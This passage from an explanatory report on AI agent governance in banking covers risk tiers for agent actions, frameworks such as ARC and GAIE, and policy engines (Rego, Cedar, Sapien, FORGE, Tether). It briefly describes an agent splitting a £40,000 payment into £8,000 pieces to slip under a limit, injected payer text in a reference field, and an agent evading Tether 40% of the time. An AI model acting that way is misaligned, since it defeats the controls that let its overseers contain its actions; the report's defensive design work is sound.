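| Change its own permissions | Access and infrastructure change | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Human-only |

Deleting old backups doesn't fit the classes as well. The nearest is probably a write to an internal system, which Hsu and colleagues mark as reversible, but a permanent deletion can't be undone. The class is therefore only a starting point, and the bank still has to consider what the particular tool does. Committing code, ExxonMobil's example of a reversible action, also becomes harder to undo as the change progresses. Hsu and colleagues rate opening a request to change code as reversible, merging the change as semi-reversible and deploying it to live systems as irreversible.

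Per-action tiers can still miss the combined effect of several actions. Hsu and colleagues describe a group of agents in which one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The group can do something that no single agent has the authority to do, so Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the whole system and recording the combined action.

A level for the whole system is still useful as an upper limit. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 BNY employees are building agents on a shared platform, and reviewing those agents one at a time would be difficult. They propose that software enforce a maximum tier for such a platform, which no agent built on it could exceed without passing a defined check. Each bank team could then set tiers below that maximum for individual actions.

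### The objection to fixed categories

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories can't account for systems whose risks change. Risks can change when developers update models, users find new purposes for them, the data changes, or staff use a system differently. They cite credit-scoring tools that lenders introduced to support decisions. The tools gained real authority as reviewers increasingly deferred to them, but their official category stayed the same.

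They propose tracking three dimensions continuously: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system works, and who is accountable for the outcome. Crossing set thresholds would trigger stronger oversight. A hospital, for example, could monitor how often doctors override a diagnostic system, because a falling rate may mean that the system is in effect making the decisions.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, develops a similar idea into a design for enforcement. An organisation sets a maximum authority for an agent, and software adjusts the agent's current authority below it as the supporting evidence changes. For two sets of permissions *A* and *B*, Shajari defines "*A* is no more permissive than *B*" so that it implies:

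```
{q : A permits q} ⊆ {q : B permits q}
```

*B* must permit every request that *A* permits. Some pairs of permissions cannot be ordered this way. If a bank halves an agent's payment limit but lets it pay new recipients, the agent gains authority in one respect and loses it in another, so no numbered scale can rank the new permissions above or below the old ones.

Shajari describes a trading order that waits in a queue after the software has authorised it. Before the order goes out, the software reduces the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence. The enforcement point then rejects the order because its authorisation is out of date, even though nobody has edited the policy. Shajari tested the design in scenarios with a simulated broker. These tests show that the mechanism can work in one setting, but not that it would choose the right limits in a real market.

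The main defence of fixed tiers is that people can audit and reassign them. An examiner can look up which tier applied to a payment on a given day and who chose it. If authority changes continuously, the examiner also needs all the evidence the software used at the time. Shajari's design would keep that history, but the examiner would have much more to check. Engin and Hand accept that decisions still require categories and that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet developed validated measures for their three dimensions.

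A fixed level of autonomy can still be changed later. ExxonMobil's framework lets the company move its data-repair system between A2 and A3 without reassessing the system's capability. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum autonomy. Developers would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. Hsu and colleagues give each assessment an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important control.

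These lists work well for deliberate changes, because a new model or tool leaves a trace in the system's settings. They are less likely to catch the credit-scoring problem that Engin and Hand describe, where only the reviewers' habits changed. A bank could keep `release_payment` in the approval tier for a year, with no change to the agent or its rules, while its operators went from reading each request to approving it within two seconds. The bank would have to monitor its operators as well as its agent to detect this.

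## How an action's risk is scored and its tier assigned

A bank that sets tiers for individual actions needs a repeatable way to choose them, or each team will judge by instinct. Besides scope, reversibility and autonomy, IMDA's risk factors include the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems that might send the agent malicious text. IMDA gives no formula for turning these factors into a tier.

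Two frameworks from mid-2026 specify how to assign an action's risk tier. ARC, by Liu and colleagues, turns twelve scores into a tier. Governed AI-Assisted Engineering (GAIE), by Kang, applies an ordered list of rules to each task. Both have flaws that are easy to miss without working through a few cases by hand.

### ARC: twelve scores and a maximum

An assessor using ARC gives an agent a score from 1 to 3 on each of these dimensions:

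| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | A business function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read or advise | Create or modify content | Execute transactions |
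| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | None over other agents | Supervises agents | Runs fleets of agents |
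| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the firm's most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External or multi-tool paths |

The assessor also records the agent's level on Feng's scale of user roles, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). The tier then follows from three rules:

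- high, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at L5;
- medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5;
- low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

An agent at L3 or L4 also moves up to medium if its scores are "borderline" between low and medium.

ARC uses the highest score because an average can hide one serious risk. Suppose an agent scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else. Its average is (11 × 1 + 3) / 12, or about 1.17, so it would be rated low on the average alone even though nobody could undo its mistakes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision-support tool that averages 1.42 but works with regulated data. ARC rates it high because of its score for handling that data.

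The average itself does no work in the published rule. If every dimension scores 1, the average is exactly 1. An average of 1.5 therefore requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score has already put the agent in the medium or high tier. Liu and colleagues say they kept the average to separate medium from low, but it can't change a single result. The borderline clause has nothing to act on either, because an agent with twelve 1s is nowhere near 1.5 and any other agent is already at least medium. Even the L5 test is probably redundant, since an agent that people only observe would normally score 3 for autonomy. What remains is one line:

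```
tier = max(d1, d2, ..., d12)
```

This rule is very strict, giving the high tier to 99.2% of the 531,441 possible sets of scores. Of the rest, 4,095 give medium and one gives low. Real agents won't be spread evenly across those sets, but the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as examples are also mostly high, with four high, three medium and none low. Even a code-completion tool whose suggestions have no effect until a developer accepts them is rated medium.

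Liu and colleagues expect the objection that ARC is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings help developers build safeguards. The first point is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't help a bank with nearly all its agents in the high tier decide which ones to review first.

The maximum also depends on the assessor getting each score right. Another of the seven examples is a transaction agent, which executes purchases and payments. Liu and colleagues give it 1 for action authority and 1 for reversibility, although their rubric reserves 3 for executing transactions. The agent comes out as medium, the same tier as the code-completion tool, but it would be high if scored by the rubric. They describe these scores as illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently.

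### GAIE: ordered rules

GAIE classifies tasks for agents that write a bank's software. Kang argues that the same method would work in other fields with a different list of regulated functions. It uses four properties of a task:

- regulatory impact, which is strategic if the regulator requires human oversight of that function and non-strategic otherwise;
- customer proximity, which is direct, indirect or internal;
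- reversibility, which is irreversible, partial or full;
- data sensitivity, which is personal, business or public.

Kang has three tiers, none of them human-only, and numbers them in the opposite direction from ARC, so this section describes them instead of using their numbers. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and later approves the deployment. In the middle tier, a person approves only the deployment. In the lightest, the code goes live automatically and software monitors it.

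The classifier works down a list and stops at the first rule that matches. Here θ is a confidence threshold that the bank chooses:

```
1. regulatory impact is strategic                   -> strictest
2. customer proximity is direct                     -> middle
3. proximity is indirect and the data is personal   -> middle
4. proximity is indirect and the task irreversible  -> middle
5. confidence in these four values is below θ       -> strictest
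6. the task connects directly to a strategic
   function                                         -> strictest
   the task connects to one through other
   components                                       -> middle
7. anything else                                    -> lightest
```

Kang claims that this algorithm has two safety properties. Monotonicity means that raising any of the four risks never reduces the oversight a task receives. Fail-safety means that a task never gets too little oversight, provided the four values are correct or the software detects that they are uncertain. The proof sketch for monotonicity relies on the rules running from strictest to lightest, but rules 5 and 6 can return the strictest tier and come after three rules that return the middle one.

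The tier assignment is not monotonic, because a task can get less oversight when it moves closer to customers. This happens with a fully reversible, non-strategic task that involves only business data, when confidence is below θ. If the task is internal, none of rules 1 to 4 applies and rule 5 puts it in the strictest tier. If it faces customers directly, rule 2 puts it in the middle tier and the classifier never checks confidence.

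The same case also violates fail-safety. If the software detected uncertainty about regulatory impact and the task really was strategic, the task would still go ahead with one approval instead of two.

Rule 6 produces the same problem without any uncertainty, so the problem would remain even if Kang objected that confidence will rarely be equal for an internal task and a customer-facing one. If a shared component connects directly to the bank's credit-approval service, a change to it gets the strictest tier when the component is internal, but only the middle tier when customers also use it directly.

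The repair is to put every check that can return the strictest tier first:

```
1. strategic, or confidence below θ, or directly
   connected to a strategic function                -> strictest
2. direct proximity; or indirect proximity with
   personal data or an irreversible task; or
   connected through other components               -> middle
3. anything else                                    -> lightest
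```

If confidence and connections stay the same, moving a task closer to customers can no longer loosen its tier. Running all the original rules and keeping the strictest result would have the same effect, and GAIE would then take the maximum, as ARC does. The drawback is that more customer-facing tasks need two approvals. Kang's central estimate is that agents work at 55% of their unsupervised speed in the strictest tier and 85% in the middle one, but these figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements.

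Even with the rules reordered, an internal task that is irreversible and involves personal data can end up in the lightest tier, because rules 3 and 4 apply only to tasks that affect customers indirectly. Kang describes that tier as being for tasks whose risks are all low, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this. Adding a rule that sends every irreversible task to at least the middle tier would fix the problem.

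Kang's six worked examples don't reveal any of these problems. All the internal tasks in the examples are fully reversible, and none of the six examples tests low confidence. Kang lists machine-checked proofs as future work, and a proof checker would have rejected the argument about the order of the rules.

### Gates that low scores cannot offset

ARC's maximum gives long-term memory the same weight as the power to move money. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue for a narrower approach in regulated finance, which is to pick out the few properties that should always count. They work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the paper is a research proposal, not a description of how the bank runs its agents.

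One proposal is to keep ten properties separate rather than combine them into a single "compensatory" score, in which low values on some dimensions can make up for a high value on another. Four matters would be hard gates that low values elsewhere could not offset: access to payments, regulated effects on customers, security exposure, and authority to take irreversible actions.

In a tiering rule, a gate would set a minimum:

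```
tier = the stricter of
       (the tier the gates require,
        the tier the remaining scores suggest)
```

A bank could then average the remaining scores without hiding a serious risk. Hsu and colleagues apply similar logic to test results. In their scheme, an agent that fails even one safety requirement doesn't get a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

A bank that uses gates still has to decide how to apply them. Payments access could cover both a £5 refund and a £40,000 transfer, and the bank might reasonably want different minimum tiers for them. It also needs a test for whether an action is "irreversible", which is harder to define than it seems.

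### What counts as reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can put that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. Even if the sending bank has a perfect record of the transaction, a released payment fails the last two conditions, because the money is at another bank and only that bank or its customer can return it.

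Even a good copy may not be enough to undo an action cleanly. In their file experiments, restoring a saved version brought back the original text but erased work that someone else had added since. They had also classed a commit in Git, a widely used system for tracking code changes, as exactly reversible, but their standard undo command did not restore everything when the commit completed a pending merge.

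The risk of a tool call can depend as much on its arguments as on the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents that run on small language models, assigns risk to each call together with its arguments, because the same tool can run a filtered delete or an unfiltered bulk delete. In the invented bank, deleting backups from 2015 and deleting every backup shouldn't automatically share a tier.

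A bank could take these classifications from its suppliers, but the choice of source can materially change which tools need approval. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared such markings with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that the two sources led to different approval decisions for 61 of them. Of these, 20 needed approval only under the draft labels and 41 only under the makers' markings. The draft labels are also judgements, so the comparison doesn't establish which source was right.

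### Tiers in a Singapore IT department

IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore-based business-automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before letting the agent act, Dayos sorted its work into tiers. It first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

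| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a fix, and acts when the user confirms |
| Approval | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| Human-only | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Takes no action |

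Dayos numbers its tiers, but they closely match the named ones. It also usefully considers whether human review is realistic. ARC measures how much oversight an agent has and GAIE prescribes how much it should have, but neither scores whether a reviewer could provide that oversight.

In the autonomous tier, a reviewer audits a sample of actions biweekly. According to the case study, errors cause no lasting damage because every action in this tier is reversible. That seems too confident, because someone who tricks the agent into resetting a colleague's password could read private messages well before the next audit, and resetting the password again wouldn't undo that. The boundary between tiers is also unclear in places. Access requests are in the autonomous tier and permission changes are for humans only, but granting access usually changes someone's permissions. IMDA's account doesn't include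 the cut-off scores or any error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but not how well Dayos chose its tiers.

### Scoring the bank agent's four actions

ARC scores whole agents, but five of its dimensions can vary from one action to the next. These are reasonable scores for the invented bank:

| Dimension | Read the log | Delete old backups | Release the £40,000 | Change own permissions |
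|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Highest** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| Average | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Under ARC's rule, all four actions are high risk. Data sensitivity alone makes reading the log high risk, because the log contains customers' payment details. The average, which ARC calculates but doesn't use, would have separated reading the log from the other three actions.

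GAIE gives more varied results, but some are worse. If the bank adopts the Bank of Thailand's list of strategic functions, releasing the payment goes to the strictest tier. Deleting backups is internal, so it can go to the lightest tier despite being irreversible and involving personal data. Changing permissions isn't on the list either, so it reaches the strictest tier only if the bank's map of connections records that the agent's permissions lead directly to the payment tool.

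Hard gates separate the actions more sensibly:

| Action | ARC | GAIE, as published | Gates that apply | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | High | Lightest | None | Autonomous |
| Delete old backups | High | Lightest | Irreversible action | Approval |
| Release the £40,000 | High | Strictest | Payments, irreversible action | Approval |
| Change own permissions | High | Strictest or lightest, depending on the map | Security exposure | Human-only |

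An agent can read data autonomously, but doing so affects the risk of its later actions. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software applies its highest risk class to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The bank could do the same, so an agent that has just read the log would need approval to email anyone outside the bank.

Deleting backups belongs in the approval tier as long as the deletion is permanent. The bank could also give the agent a tool that moves old backups to cheaper storage and keeps them there for 30 days. That would free disk space and allow the backups to be restored during that time, so the tool could reasonably go in the autonomous tier. Moving the backups to another folder on the same disk would be just as reversible but wouldn't free any space.

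Permission changes should be human-only, while the payment needs just an approval, because one mistaken approval of a permission change can affect many later actions. The gates alone don't account for this difference. An operator who wrongly approves the payment loses at most £40,000, but if they wrongly approve a higher limit for the agent, every later payment can go out under that limit. Dayos also reserved permission changes for people.

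### Would another assessor choose the same tier?

Neither ARC nor GAIE comes with evidence that two assessors would reach the same result. Kang plans to consult five to eight practitioners but hadn't done so when the paper came out. The nearest evidence, from studies of related judgements, isn't very reassuring.

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three AI systems rated 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale, and the researchers settled the larger disagreements. A human expert who hadn't seen the results then rated 150 of the tools, choosing the same level for 60% of them and a level no more than one away for 77.3%. The weighted kappa was 0.362, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the large disagreements concerned vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated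 more cautiously. A bank can expect similar disagreement over how to rate access to its payment logs.

In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse for each of 156 proposed actions. All three agreed on 79, about half. Agreement was somewhat better on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, with a chance-corrected score of 0.543 compared with 0.437 for the full choice. The simpler question matters for tiering because it separates the autonomous tier from the approval tier.

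In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same rubric to decide when someone should interrupt an agent. Out of 56 actions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 respectively, and no action appeared on all three lists.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3, giving the same score on 60% and scores within one level of each other on 96.7%. They disagreed most where documentation described a control but there was no file or setting to confirm it. This suggests basing tier scores on facts an assessor can check, such as a tool's permissions or a tested undo procedure, rather than on whether the risk feels "medium".

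Small scoring disagreements matter more when the highest score sets the tier than when the average does. Suppose an agent is truly medium-risk, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each of ARC's twelve dimensions. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and one is enough to put the agent in the high tier. Averaging would reduce the effect of a wrong 3, but also of a correct one. Using a few gates that assessors can check leaves fewer chances for error.

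The choice of formula can also change an agent's risk label. In *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for listing an agent's tools, data and permissions, two formulas ranked agents in a fairly similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave them the same label, out of five, only 46% of the time. The paper recommends using its score to decide what to review first and to notice changes, not to certify an agent automatically.

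### Do the scores predict incidents?

Agreement between two assessors wouldn't prove that the tiers are right, because both could consistently overrate memory and underrate deletion. Pochampally shows how agreement can mislead, using a crude rule that looks for risky words and was written with knowledge of the benchmark. The rule matched the students' majority judgement more often than eight of ten AI models did. But across 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether an action was reversible, the rule's decision changed in only 9.

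Risk scores should be judged by whether actions with higher scores cause more or worse incidents, but neither framework has been tested this way. ARC's examples are hypothetical, and Kang has no data from live systems.

Such a test would be hard to run, because the tiers change the outcome they are supposed to predict. If the invented bank never lets its agent change permissions, the agent will cause no permission incidents, and a simple count would make the human-only tier look safest. Incidents in the autonomous tier are easier to interpret, since no approver steps in. For the approval tier, the bank could count the proposals that approvers reject because they would have caused harm, though that only works if approvers actually check the proposals. For human-only actions, it could run the agent in a test copy of the system and record what it tries to do.

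## How policy is written as rules a machine can check

Once a bank has given each action a tier, it has to express those tiers in a form that a policy engine can apply. The engine computes one function:

```
decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, escalate or deny
```

The tool and its arguments come from the agent's call. The state is everything else that affects the answer, such as who has approved the payment and what time it is. The policy is the current version of the rules. The same four inputs always give the same answer, so an examiner who has all four can repeat any decision in the log.

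In its simplest form, the policy depends only on the tool's name:

```
read_payment_log     → allow
delete_backups       → escalate
release_payment      → escalate
change_permissions   → deny
```

This rule would work, but it treats a £5 refund the same as a £40,000 transfer and doesn't define what counts as an approval. A more useful rule also checks the arguments and the state.

The arguments in a call need particular care because the agent writes them. If the invented bank's agent mistakenly enters a £40,000 payment as £4,000, a rule that relies on that figure will apply the wrong limit. It is safer for the enforcement point to look up the payment by its number and pass the bank's own record to the engine.

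### A payment rule in Rego

Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent, works on structured data such as a tool call or a payment record. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, every line inside a rule's braces must hold for the rule to apply, but when several rules share a name, only one of them has to apply. A rule can return any value, such as "allow" or "escalate".

Suppose the bank wants its agent to release a held payment only if staff have confirmed the payee's account, the amount is no more than £50,000, and someone other than the employee who gave the agent its task has approved the release.

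```
package bank.payments

# If no rule below applies, refuse.
default decision := "deny"

# The payment itself is acceptable.
eligible if {
    input.tool == "release_payment"
    input.payment.payee_account in data.confirmed_payees
    input.payment.currency == "GBP"
    input.payment.amount <= 50000
}

# An authorised second person has approved it.
second_person if {
    input.approved_by in data.payment_approvers
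    input.approved_by != input.requested_by
}

decision := "allow" if {
    eligible
    second_person
}

decision := "escalate" if {
    eligible
    not second_person
}
```

An employee with the login ops-14 told the agent to clear the backlog. Staff have since phoned the customer, learned that the payee recently changed its company name, and added the account to the confirmed list. The agent now asks to release the £40,000. The table compares a request that a colleague, ops-22, has approved with one that only ops-14 has approved.

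| Line | Approved by ops-22 | Approved by ops-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is `release_payment` | True | True |
| Account is on the confirmed list | True | True |
| Currency is GBP | True | True |
| 40,000 is no more than 50,000 | True | True |
| **`eligible`** | **True** | **True** |
| Approver is on the approvers' list | True | True |
| Approver differs from ops-14 | True | False |
| **`second_person`** | **True** | **Undefined** |
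| **`decision`** | **"allow"** | **"escalate"** |

A rule is "undefined" when one of its lines fails, so it has no value. Before staff confirmed the account, `eligible` was undefined too, so neither decision rule applied and the policy returned its default, "deny". The bank could have escalated unconfirmed accounts instead, but then a tired approver could release the money without anyone phoning the customer.

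Without the currency check, the agent could release 50,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is well over £100,000. The bank needs the approvers' list even if it trusts all its staff, because without the list a missing approval could count as a second person. This would happen if the payment system recorded the missing approval as `null`, an explicit empty value, because `null` differs from ops-14. If the system left the field out instead, the comparison would be undefined and the line would fail.

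Missing data is more dangerous in a prohibition. A rule that denies payments with `fraud_flag == true` won't apply if the fraud system is down and the flag is absent. Rules for batches can also go wrong, because a Rego condition that uses a variable is normally met if at least one value satisfies it. A carelessly written rule could approve fifty payments because one of them goes to a confirmed payee. The author has to make the rule check every payment, for example with the keyword `every`.

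### Permissions and prohibitions in Cedar

Cedar is a narrower language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed for deciding who may do what. AWS also uses it to control tool calls on its agent platform, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Each request names a principal (here, the agent), an action, a resource such as a payment, and a context that holds other facts. Every policy either permits or forbids. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining them:

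1. If any forbid policy applies, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy applies, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The invented bank could write its human-only tier like this:

```
// No agent may change permissions.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"changePermissions", resource)
when { principal is Agent };
```

Cedar would deny the change even without this policy, unless another policy permitted it. The prohibition protects the bank from a later mistake. If a colleague permits the operations team's agents to do anything in the payment system, the agents still can't change permissions. A Rego author can get the same result but has to write into the rules that a prohibition overrides a permit.

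Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the program that calls it has to add escalation. One way is to define a second action, `submitForApproval`, and check it whenever Cedar denies `releasePayment`. If Cedar allows the submission, the program holds the payment for a person to review. If Cedar denies both, the program blocks the payment. The policy author must put absolute prohibitions on both actions, or a payment that the bank meant to forbid will arrive in an approver's queue.

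When a policy causes an error, for example by referring to a missing attribute, Cedar skips it. Skipping a permission is safe, but skipping a prohibition may let an action through. Cedar's designers rejected the option of denying every request that triggered an error, because one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could suddenly stop a whole application. Cedar reports the errors with its decision, so the calling program can still deny the request. For payments, a temporary stoppage is probably better than an unnoticed gap in the fraud rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) apply Cedar to agents and take the stricter approach, blocking the action if the engine or the software around it fails.

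### What Cedar's limits make provable

Cedar has no loops, and its policies can't change any data. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that these limits keep evaluation times short and make the order of policies irrelevant. They also make it possible to prove properties of the policies.

Some of these proofs cover Cedar itself. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) described the policy language's design in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar denies requests by default and that a prohibition always overrides a permission, whatever policies a customer writes. They then ran many random tests to check that the working software matched the Lean description.

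Other proofs concern a customer's own policies. Cedar can translate these policies into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver finds a counterexample to a claim about the policies if, and only if, one exists. In a to-do list application, Cutler and colleagues rewrote a set of policies that prevented interns from creating lists, then checked whether the new set was equivalent to the old one. The solver found an intern who could view their own lists under the old policies but not under the new ones. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

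The invented bank could check whether any request would lead the agent to release a payment that the same person requested and approved. A "no" would cover every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. But the check wouldn't reveal that two employees share a login or that £50,000 is too high a limit.

The tradeoff is that policy writers can express less. In the version of Cedar that Cutler and colleagues describe, a policy could multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable, so a bank that wanted to apply its sterling limit to foreign payments would have had to convert the amounts before calling Cedar. In their 2024 tests, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. This speed matters less for agents than for busy websites, because an agent usually waits much longer for its language model than for either engine.

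### Five payments of £8,000

The bank now decides that approving small payments wastes time and lets the agent release anything under £10,000 to a confirmed payee. If the policy's author only adds an "allow" rule to the Rego policy, a small payment without approval will match both that rule and the "escalate" rule, and Open Policy Agent will return an error because `decision` has two values. The author also has to exclude small payments from the "escalate" rule.

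A worse problem with the corrected policy is that an agent that can create payments as well as release them can send £40,000 to one payee as five payments of £8,000. Each payment is under the limit, and the engine evaluates each one without considering the others. Even without an attack, an agent that is refused a £40,000 payment could split it this way to complete its task.

Rules like these are stateless, meaning that the engine remembers nothing from one request to the next. Mondl and colleagues call Cedar "stateless by design" and note that this limits its use for agents whose permissions depend on earlier steps. For the split payment, the remedy is fairly simple. Another program keeps a running total and supplies it as part of the state, and the rule becomes:

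```
released to this payee in the last 24 hours + this amount < £10,000
```

The first £8,000 goes out, but the second would bring the total to £16,000, so the engine escalates it. The program has to update the total in the same step as each decision. Otherwise, the agent could send all five requests at once, and the engine would read a total of zero for each. Even a correct total doesn't stop the agent from sending £8,000 a day, or £8,000 to each of five payees. The bank would need further totals to limit those payments.

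A running total also leaves out the order of the agent's actions and where its information came from. Three systems from 2026 keep more of that history, but each returns only allow or deny, so a bank would still have to add its own approval step.

### Checking the order of actions

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, treat a policy as a pattern of permitted tool calls. They work mainly at Google and write the pattern as a regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use to search text. A pattern for the backlog task might look like this:

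```
read_payment_log@log .
retry_payment(payment_id = PREDICATE(failed_in_log))*
```

The dot means "then", the asterisk means "any number of times", and `@log` saves the result of the call. `failed_in_log` is a short function that checks whether the saved log lists the payment as failed.

Sapien turns the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them. At the start, the agent can only read the log. Reading it moves the automaton to its next state, where the agent can retry only payments that the log lists as failed. Sapien always denies `release_payment` because the pattern doesn't include it. If the bank added one `release_payment` without an asterisk, the agent could release one payment per task, and Sapien would stop the other four payments of £8,000.

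Sapien is designed for general assistants, so a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent reads any outside data. When a task depends on information the agent hasn't fetched yet, such as the items on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the pattern and fills it once the agent has that information. Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against an agent that an attacker fully controls. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer. Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones.

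However, a vague request produces a loose policy, and nobody reviews it before it takes effect. An examiner might reasonably object to thousands of payment rules that no person has read. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit agents with a single purpose. The invented agent has only one job, so its team could write the pattern by hand and review it once.

Sapien returns each refusal to the agent, which can then try something else. Tiffany and colleagues chose this over escalation to avoid burdening users, but they say that permission for actions such as large transfers may need a separate confirmation policy.

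### Tracing what influenced an action

An agent can take steps in the right order for the wrong reason. For example, an outside payer might type "urgent, release immediately" in a payment's reference field, where the agent reads it in the log. If the agent then asks to release the payment, the request might look normal, but the bank would want to know that an outsider's text could have prompted it.

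FORGE, a system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls, results and approvals. It links two events wherever the earlier one may have influenced the later one. Authors write the rules in Datalog, an older database language that inspired Rego. These rules adapt two of their examples to the bank:

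```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ReleasePayment(a), Tainted(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The top line marks the payer's text as tainted. The middle line passes the mark to anything that depends on the text, including the agent's request. This rule applies repeatedly, so the mark reaches the request even if the text passes through three other agents first. The last line blocks the release unless someone has approved it.

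FORGE works out the tainted mark from the history, whereas a stateless rule would need another program to supply it. Datalog suits this because it can follow a chain of any length and always finish, and its running time grows at a manageable rate as more events are recorded.

The main drawback is excessive caution. It is hard to tell which sentence led a language model to make a particular request, so FORGE treats anything the agent has read as a possible influence on what it does next. Once the agent in the example has read one payer's message, every later release would need approval, even for unrelated payments.

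Palumbo and colleagues also say their guarantee holds only if every action passes through FORGE, the recorded facts are accurate, and the policy matches what its users intended. If the payment system doesn't mark reference fields as outside text, the rules will never block anything. The bank must also choose whether FORGE allows or denies an action when no rule applies.

### Observing what a command does

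A call to `release_payment` has a clear purpose, but many agents on cloud systems run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a command that starts a script could do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and observes what it does. The system makes the effects permanent if the policy permits them and discards them otherwise. It also holds any outgoing network request until it has checked it against the policy.

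Tether attaches labels such as "public" or "sensitive" to files. In the main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive company inventory over the report, so the report becomes sensitive too. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether denies it. A rule that checked only the text of the command would treat both uploads alike.

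People write Tether policies in Lean, which lets them prove statements about sequences of actions of any length. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that under their 24-rule test policy, secret data never leaves the local system. Such proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. In early trials, an AI agent told to get past Tether succeeded 40% of the time by exploiting gaps in this identification. The rate fell to zero after two rounds of fixes.

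On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs that were within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because a command that searches every file on a computer has to open the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them. Even a low error rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a 4.7% rate means about 470 wrong blocks for every attack stopped.

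The 4.7% may also be optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Tracing slowed their experiments considerably, and the current version can block database queries and background programs but doesn't follow them. A bank's agents are likely to need databases. Writing the policy also takes work, which Sistla and colleagues compare to developing policies for SELinux, a Linux security system whose practical policies took about five years to develop.

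### Hard rules and a model's judgement

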